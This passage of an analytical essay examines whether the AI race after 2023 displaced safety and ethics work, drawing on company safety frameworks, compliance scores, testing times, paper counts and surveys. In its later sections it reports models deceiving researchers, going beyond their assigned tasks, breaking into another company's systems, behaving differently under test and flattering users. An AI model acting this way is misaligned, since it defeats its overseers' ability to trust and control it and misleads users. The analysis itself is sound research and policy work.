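4. If the model really was close to the next level, keep training paused until the security measures were in place.
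5. If the model had already passed that level, lock down its weights at once and consider deleting them.

These tests measured what the model could do without its training to refuse harmful requests, because a thief could probably remove that training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic also had to have leading experts spend dozens of hours on each subject trying to get past its safeguards. It could release the model only if they failed to get help that would make a catastrophe much easier to cause.

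OpenAI scored its models before and after adding safeguards, and the second score decided whether it could release a model or develop it further. Suppose a new model scored high for helping people write malicious software, and engineers then added filters. If the score fell to medium, OpenAI could release the model. If it stayed high, the company could continue to develop the model but not release it. If a model still scored critical after safeguards, OpenAI could not develop it further.

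The people who had to follow these rules could also change them. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, but Anthropic had to publish any change before it took effect. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. At OpenAI, an internal group gave advice, the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board, which had just tried and failed to remove the chief executive, could overrule it.

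The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the plan and thought it better than expected. But Mowshowitz thought it was vague in places and set the critical thresholds too high, and warned that it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the measurements.

### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered these for the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole group settled the rest.

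The average score was 53%. The frontier labs did better, with OpenAI at 83%, Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73% and Meta at 67%. Apple, which signed last, scored 13%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The same paper gives 22.9% elsewhere, but the average can't be that high if, as it also reports, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. On labelling AI-generated sound and images they averaged 92%, but half of them made no models that generate either and mostly passed automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%.

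One of the 30 questions, closely related to displacement, was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. To pass, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, Google partly because it had built safety assessments into its launch preparations. But Google had launched Bard in 2023 against the written advice of two of its reviewers, so a published procedure is weak evidence that managers listen to the people who carry it out.

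Scores based on public documents can be too low or too high. A company with excellent security scores zero for it if the details are kept secret. A company can also keep a point while acting against the promise elsewhere. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its services prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores also do not show whether the promises changed what a company did. OpenAI came first on evidence that ran to the end of 2024, the year in which it closed two teams working on long-term dangers and faced complaints that it had given one of them too little computing power. Each question counts for only 3.3 percentage points, so a serious failure in one area barely changes the total.

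The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a harder test, because outside experts judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+. None of the eight companies earned more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. The institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence for now, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, a company can keep most of its promises and get a poor grade if it promised too little.

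### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic changed its policy several times after 2023, and OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. This table lists the main changes, based on OpenAI's revised framework and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic last updated in July 2026.

| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests every six months, not three, and no fixed safety buffer | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing, and nobody could say how big the buffer should be |
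| March 2025 | Anthropic | No more promise to define each new level before reaching the one below it | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk | It does not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | The few employees who could steal a model add little to the risk |
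| February 2026 | Anthropic | No general promise to pause, but regular public reports on risk | A company that pauses alone may make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, not all staff with regular clearance | Some details are too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely |

Most of the stated reasons are at least plausible, and some of the changes may be improvements. The May 2025 change looks worse because Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections that same month, so it had relaxed part of the standard just before it had to meet it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion unconvincing, and pointed out that the old critical level described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

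OpenAI also changed its rule for releases. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would stop distinguishing low from medium risk and focus on whether a model reached the high or critical level. It would also study new dangers, such as models that hide their abilities or resist being shut down. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI replaced the old limit of medium risk after safeguards with a promise not to release very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the danger. The word "sufficiently" leaves more to the company's judgment than the old limit did.

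The changes most important to the question of displacement are about how companies respond to rivals. In 2023 Anthropic committed to measuring the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, because if those posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the second version of the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

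In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the general promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justified this by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Teams in Armstrong's race model reason the same way. Anthropic (2026) also blamed slow government action, a political climate that favoured competitiveness, and tests that could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high.

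Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with an extremely capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers the case where a careless competitor is close behind, when the race models predict the greatest pressure to cut corners. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

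Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old rule discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger enormous costs. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it was likely to break. They also stressed that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in use. It had withdrawn promises about the future, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models. They still worried that other companies might weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

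### Whether any rule stopped a release

To meet its own level 3 standard, Anthropic built programs that screen both questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. These protections changed a product but did not keep it off the market, and the company found their cost reasonable. This is good evidence that a written threshold can make a company do safety work, but Anthropic did not have to choose between that work and staying competitive.

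In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a different model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

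OpenAI halted work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks for models it planned to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

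A company that cared only about winning would not have made those sacrifices voluntarily. But OpenAI's framework was incomplete when it was needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, notes that the company had not yet worked out its response to critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore designed many of the precautions after the warning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it then began to rewrite the framework. The accident at Hugging Face may have influenced OpenAI's decision to slow down as much as the threshold did. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

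Later that month OpenAI did cancel a release, confirming that GPT-6.1 Astra would not come out (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

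This is the clearest case of a frontier lab giving up a finished product for safety reasons while its competitors pressed ahead. The commercial loss was limited, though, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before and brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The decision may also have made commercial sense, since few businesses want software that lies and exceeds its instructions. Andreessen and Verdon predicted that the market would punish such faults. The reports also do not connect the decision to a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI seems to have applied a separate internal standard for model behavior, which it could presumably have set aside without breaking a public promise.

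A company that cancels a model's release can still use the model itself. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest of these models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, a rule that covers only releases protects customers but does not slow the race to build more powerful models.

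### Real limits or a substitute for law

There is good evidence that the promises of 2023 affected what companies did. Anthropic built safeguards to meet its policy, and OpenAI slowed its training when a model approached a threshold. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish similar frameworks. These laws grew partly out of the voluntary promises, which counts against the suspicion that companies made those promises to prevent regulation.

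The suspicion that the promises helped to forestall a law fits the federal government better. The White House described the July commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and three years later Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. President Biden's executive order imposed some duties, but his successor revoked it. Confirming the suspicion, however, would require evidence that legislators held back because of the promises. They may have held back because they feared losing to China or could not agree on legislation.

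A stronger objection is that the companies write the rules, judge whether they have followed them, and change them when they become expensive. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, takes the example of AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's critical threshold includes progress at five times the normal rate for several months. If that means seven months, AI would make almost three years' worth of ordinary progress before reaching the threshold. Anthropic's comparable threshold is twice the normal rate. The critique adds that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside evaluator checked.

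In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies are deciding how much risk is acceptable, a decision that belongs to the public. They compare AI with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe but did not state what probability of one the company would accept, so outsiders could not have decided whether they agreed with that level of risk.

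The commitments also treated AI safety and AI ethics differently. The White House promises covered bias and discrimination, but Silva and Oduro found that most of the company frameworks that can delay a release have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and none for discrimination. They name two exceptions, from the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere. At Nvidia, large-scale unlawful discrimination leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Under most of the other frameworks, a company could release a model it knew treated Black loan applicants worse than white ones without violating the framework.

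## Counts of research papers and of testing time

Reporters and courts learned about particular decisions mostly because someone was unhappy with them. Counts of research papers and of testing time also cover the months when nobody complained. In principle, these counts are the best way to compare 2023 with the years before and after, but most paper counts combine several years.

### Company research before ChatGPT

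Few companies published much on AI ethics even before the chatbot race. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) studied 519 companies that published AI research, using data up to 2022. In the latest version, from January 2026, 34.5% of the companies (about 179) had published at least one paper on responsible AI. Ahmed's December 2024 summary gave 11.2% (about 58). Because the figure tripled for the same number of companies, any count of this kind is best treated as approximate.

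Between 2018 and 2022, industry's share of the research at responsible AI conferences stayed between 20% and 23%, while its share at conventional AI conferences rose from 29% to 37%. Companies' role in research on AI's harms did not grow along with their role in mainstream AI research, but that lag does not amount to displacement, and the figures predate the commercial race of 2023.

Ahmed and his co-authors add in a footnote that the 2023 meeting of FAccT, the leading conference on fairness and accountability in AI, looked similar. That is weak evidence about the race, because researchers had probably finished most of the work presented there before Microsoft and Google launched their chatbots.

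### The shift towards alignment and testing

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers the period of the race itself. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", then used a language model to discard papers that were not really about safety or reliability. That left 383 papers from companies and 795 from universities. A language model also put each paper into one of eight categories. For most results, the team divided credit for joint work, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

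The companies published more and more on alignment and testing, while their work on ethics and bias shrank. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only university researchers still give ethics and bias much attention. They chart the yearly totals but do not print the numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came between 2022 and 2023.

Competition may have caused the decline in bias research, since a company has little reason to publicise bias in a product it is selling. But the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), attributes the decline to concern about existential risk as well as commercial pressure. To the extent that concern about existential risk caused the decline, safety rather than commerce displaced ethics.

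Part of the decline could also come from a change in how the research is labeled. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of the model's personality, which they correct before release. Each paper could have only one category, so a paper about training a chatbot not to stereotype women might count as alignment.

Safety research as a whole does not seem to have suffered in the same way. It made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. The paper's totals are inconsistent, since the company and university papers add up to 8,261 rather than 9,439, but the companies' share is higher on every version of the figures. If commercial pressure had driven out safety research in general, companies would probably have the lower share. But a company that keeps its best engineering secret and publishes its safety work will also have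 a high share.

### What the 4% figure means

The best-known result from this study is that only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks (67 of 1,527, a total adjusted for joint authorship). Most of the other 96% were not about safety; a paper on making a model run faster, for instance, would be among them. The AI Disclosures Project, where Strauss works, therefore misread its own numbers when it announced the result in *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) and claimed that 96% of the companies' "safety" output stops at concerns that arise before a product reaches the market.

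Universities did only slightly better, at 6%, although they had no chatbots to sell. Commercial motives can therefore explain only part of the neglect. The differences between topics are more revealing:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
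| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 15 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addictive features | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Overall, the universities published a little over two papers for every one from a company. The two groups published nearly the same number on accuracy, but the universities published almost seven times as many on misinformation. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. The pattern fits Andreessen's claim that sellers are careful about faults that buyers can see, and also the objection that they are less careful about harm to others.

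The numbers are small, though, and Strauss and colleagues found these papers using a short list of search terms. For medicine they list "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search may have missed a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients.

### Safety research that also improves the product

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, used a narrower definition. They counted only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and only from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Between January 2022 and July 2024 they found 80 papers, which they sorted by hand:

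- 31 on better ways to use human feedback in training;
- 19 on interpretability, which tries to work out what is going on inside a model;
- 10 on robustness, or behaving well when given unusual inputs;
- 9 on testing for dangerous abilities;
- 11 on five other subjects, including honesty and the tendency to seek power.

The count included no papers on the risks that arise when several AI systems interact, or on controlling a model that its developer does not trust.

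The largest group has obvious commercial value. In the standard method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind they preferred. Researchers developed this as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their owners. Interpretability may help companies comply with laws that many governments are considering, which would require AI decisions to be explainable. Delaney and colleagues expected slow progress without outside money on subjects that offer companies few such benefits, such as deliberately building small models that deceive people so that researchers can test possible fixes on them.

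Competition could therefore leave the amount of safety research unchanged, or increase it, while steering researchers towards work that improves the product. That would still be displacement if a company dropped less profitable projects to keep up with a rival. The total of 80 papers does not show whether any company did this, because it combines the eleven months before ChatGPT's release with the twenty months after it.

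### Whether safety and ethics researchers work together

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model then classified as relevant. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both. They classified authors by the same method, using all of each person's papers, and left out anyone who had written only one paper.

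The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations, meaning pairs of people who have written a paper together, are between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Network researchers call the share of collaborations between people of the same kind "homophily".

Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are within their own field. Both figures are lower than the overall one because a collaboration between the fields lowers the percentage for each field but counts only once in the total. All three percentages fit if, out of every 1,000 collaborations, 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each. Then 831 collaborations, or 83.1%, stay within a field. Safety researchers take part in 638 collaborations, and 469 of these, or 73.5%, are with each other. Ethics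 researchers take part in 531, and 362 of these, or 68.2%, are with each other.

If the same people had chosen their partners without regard to field, about 506 of the 1,000 collaborations (51%) would still have been within a single field. The actual share was 83.1%, so the division is real, but its size should be judged against 51%, not zero.

This arithmetic also has no separate category for people who do both kinds of research, who made up 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller apparently either excluded them or assigned each of them to one side. If they excluded this group, 83.1% describes only the specialists and makes the whole field look more divided than it is. However, some of the group may have been misclassified as doing both, since "transparency" was on the list of ethics terms and safety researchers also use the word.

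In another of their tests, the divide between safety and ethics researchers appeared smaller. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been assigned at random. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were no closer to each other than to safety researchers.

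Division within the field does not necessarily mean that it lost anything to commerce. The division might have made displacement easier if two groups that both blamed competition seldom worked together to oppose it, but coauthorship records contain no evidence of whether this happened.

### Whether either field shrank

Roytburg and Miller chart each field's yearly growth but don't print the numbers. Their 2025 data also lack NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest AI conferences, which supplied 1,444 of the 6,442 papers from the earlier years alone. A lower total for 2025 would therefore not mean that people were doing less research.

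The counts by ETO and by Silva and Oduro both suggest that safety research grew, with no sign that it contracted in the first year of the race.

The evidence on ethics is weaker. Silva and Oduro found that safety research overtook ethics research, but ethics research could still have been growing. It is also easier to undercount. When Roytburg and Miller tested their search terms on papers they had already classified by hand, the terms matched 68 of 75 safety papers but only 60 of 75 ethics papers, because ethics researchers use a wider vocabulary. The language model used to check the results matched two human readers on 91% and 94% of a sample, but it could not recover papers the search had missed.

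Probably neither field shrank as a whole, but research on bias declined inside the companies. Conference totals can hide such a decline because universities publish so much of the work.

### What papers leave out

A company can do safety research without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may not want its rivals to read about methods that make a model both safer and more capable, and that describing a defence can help an attacker get round it. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety studies in one year and publishes 8, then completes 15 two years later and publishes 6. Its paper count would fall by 25%, even though it completed 50% more studies.

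Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general fall in published papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting by Heikkilä and Morris that the company might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. Google had formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging its two main AI laboratories, and later put it in charge of Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT.

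But the number of papers also fell at Microsoft and at three of the six universities. Universities have no chatbot secrets to protect, so part of the fall must have another cause, perhaps a delay in adding recent papers to the database. If competition did make Google more secretive, outsiders lost access to research they could have checked and used, even if the company did as much of it as before.

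Published research does not always affect products. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, and users complained that it had begun to agree with almost anything they said. Company researchers had been publishing papers on this fault, called sycophancy, since at least 2023. OpenAI later admitted that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release, and that its research on related problems had not become "part of the deployment process". According to the AI Disclosures Project, some expert testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI gave more weight to trials in which users seemed to like it.

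The project blames the problem on competition for market share. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered it an honest technical mistake, and the project offers no internal evidence that he was wrong. In either case, the number of papers on sycophancy would have been a misleading measure of how well OpenAI was protecting its users.

Counts of papers leave out much everyday ethics work. Few people would write a paper about the quick checks that Deng and colleagues describe. The ethics staff whom Microsoft and Meta moved into product groups may also have published less, whether or not they continued the work.

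### How long OpenAI tested its models

Testing time is more direct evidence than paper counts of whether companies gave up caution for speed. The main source is a Financial Times article of April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in March 2023, but gave testers only days for o3, which it released in April 2025. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

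Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but every version relies on the same eight people familiar with the matter. The figure for GPT-4 is at least consistent with Microsoft's account that testers started work on the model in late summer 2022.

OpenAI was therefore still testing GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out and when Google declared its code red. That counts against the idea that OpenAI gave up careful testing as soon as the race began. However, the public was protected for less than the full six months, because Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name.

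The sharp reductions in testing time came later. In May 2024, OpenAI reportedly gave its safety team little time to test GPT-4o and sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests had begun. "We basically failed at the process", a source said, according to Windows Central. By 2025 some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One tester said the company should be "more cautious, not less" at this point.

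The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Testers had *up to* six months for GPT-4 and *sometimes* less than a week in 2025, so the headlines compare the longest period for one model with the shortest for another. A company that releases a new version every few months may also need less time to test each one, if most of the abilities are already familiar.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI explained the shorter testing time mainly by saying it had automated much of the work, which could account for a large reduction. If a person needs five minutes to put a question to a model and judge the answer, 10,000 questions take about 21 working weeks, while a computer can finish them in a day. Automation helps much less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a question about. One source said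 testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months.

The content of the tests may matter more than their length. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for instance on material about biological weapons. Such checks need special data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done them only on older, weaker models, and The Decoder notes that the safety report for a later model, o3-mini, included such a result only for GPT-4o. Some tests also used unfinished versions of a model. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said these versions were nearly identical to the released ones.

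This is some of the best evidence of displacement after 2023, because people involved in the work described shorter tests and said competitors were the reason. Documents recording the decision, or figures from other companies, would make it stronger. It is not evidence that the same thing had happened by March 2023.

By 2026 the number of days spent testing a model before release had become a poorer measure of caution. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside testers had usually received the final version of a model shortly before launch. Tests at that stage could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo wants outside testers to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

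OpenAI has moved some way towards this. In September 2026 it said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, which therefore had an interest in the arrangement it recommended. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but judged that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

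None of this sets a minimum time for testing. annawang (2026) proposes a legal minimum in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A company could not use a substantially more capable model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Ninety days is about half the time OpenAI reportedly spent testing GPT-4, but the delay would come before employees used the model, not only before the public did.

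## Surveys, experiments and media studies of public attention

A company can overrule its safety staff even as people outside it grow more worried about AI. If competition had also displaced ethics and safety in public debate, researchers and voters should have become less concerned about AI's dangers as chatbots spread, or journalists should have written less about them. The evidence on what people believed is fairly good, but the evidence on news coverage is much thinner.

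### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in October 2023 and about fourteen months earlier, before ChatGPT came out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the later survey. The group invited people who had published in 2022 at six leading conferences and journals and offered them $50. It kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part, and most questions went to only some of them.

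Respondents to one question said how fast AI should advance worldwide, up to about 2028, for them to feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". Of those who answered, 4.8% chose much slower than the current speed, 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster.

These answers showed little support for either movement. About 38% preferred faster progress and 35% slower, but only 5% chose the option nearest to Yudkowsky's view and 16% the one nearest to Verdon's.

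Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the fear of falling behind a rival. Even without that pressure, which the Future of Life Institute had blamed for the race, most respondents did not want a slowdown. But published researchers do not usually decide when a frontier lab releases a model, and the question measured optimism rather than support for any particular policy.

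In the journal version of the AI Impacts survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 70% of researchers in 2023 thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had, compared with 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. Only 263 people answered in 2022, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, so support for safety research was effectively unchanged during the first year of the race. AI Impacts added work on bias to its examples of safety research for half of the 2023 respondents, and this made no significant difference to the answers.

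### How likely researchers thought extinction was

AI Impacts worded its question about extinction in three ways and gave each version to a different group of people. All three versions also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | People who answered | Average | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
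| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second row should not be higher than the first, but it is, by more than chance would easily explain. Naming a particular cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times smaller when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable.

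On the two versions of the question that AI Impacts had also used in 2022, the averages moved in opposite directions, by about one percentage point or less. But on a broader question, which asked researchers to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at everything, the average for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The open letters of 2023 did not make researchers noticeably more afraid, and it is unclear whether researchers became less afraid.

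Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many questions were written from the point of view of people who already fear extinction. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually be better than people at every task. AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell, who had moved from Google to the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey had left out FAccT and another ethics conference. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction.

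These objections are strong against the headline that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction, but weaker against the comparison over time, because answers to a slanted question can still show a change of opinion if the question stays the same.

Familiar harms ranked highest when AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as faked videos, drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 86% of respondents, and growing economic inequality from 71%. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, biased systems that worsen injustice came sixth, and a powerful AI that causes a catastrophe because it has the wrong goals came seventh.

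### Later surveys of researchers

In the summer of 2024, a University College London team used a very different method for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey, and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited.

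O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk, which they call a corrective to the focus of AI safety on long-term and speculative dangers. But only 4.5% named bias and 4.0% privacy, so by the same standard very few researchers shared the main concerns of AI ethics either. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

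The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided up the answers. Alignment and control had a category of its own, with 4.0%, and so did advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. All five together come to at most 12%. (The true figure may be lower, because a single answer could count in up to three categories.)

The two surveys are compatible because AI Impacts measured how likely researchers thought a disaster was, while the London team measured which danger came to mind first. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and thinks mass disinformation is almost certain might well name disinformation as the greater worry.

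O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", which is close to a definition of effective accelerationism. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 29% agreed and about 40% disagreed. This does not necessarily show a fall from the 38% who had wanted faster progress in 2023, because someone can want AI to go faster than it does now without wanting it to go as fast as possible.

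As a group, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely than those who did not to want maximum speed, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%). This fits Torres's view that accelerationists and safety advocates start from similar beliefs.

Respondents agreed more about commercial influence, and a majority thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. However, more than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and many of them compete with companies for staff and computing power.

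Researchers may have grown more cautious since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023 only 35% had preferred slower progress, but that question covered AI as a whole, and a person could want to stop the most powerful models and still want faster progress in medical imaging. The best test of whether views have changed would be to ask similar people the same question again. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results when it wrote its *FAQ*.

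### What the public wanted

For several years, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited. The figure rose to 52% by August 2023 and was 50% in June 2025. It should have fallen if AI companies' product launches were crowding out public concern about AI.

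Poll results on slowing AI down depend on the wording of the question. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, published a YouGov poll in which 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. Support for a pause was lower. That spring Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI and 25% would oppose it. YouGov had found support of around 60% with less neutral wording. Anyone who feels uneasy about AI can easily say they want it to go slower, but supporting a pause means accepting that a particular kind of work will stop.

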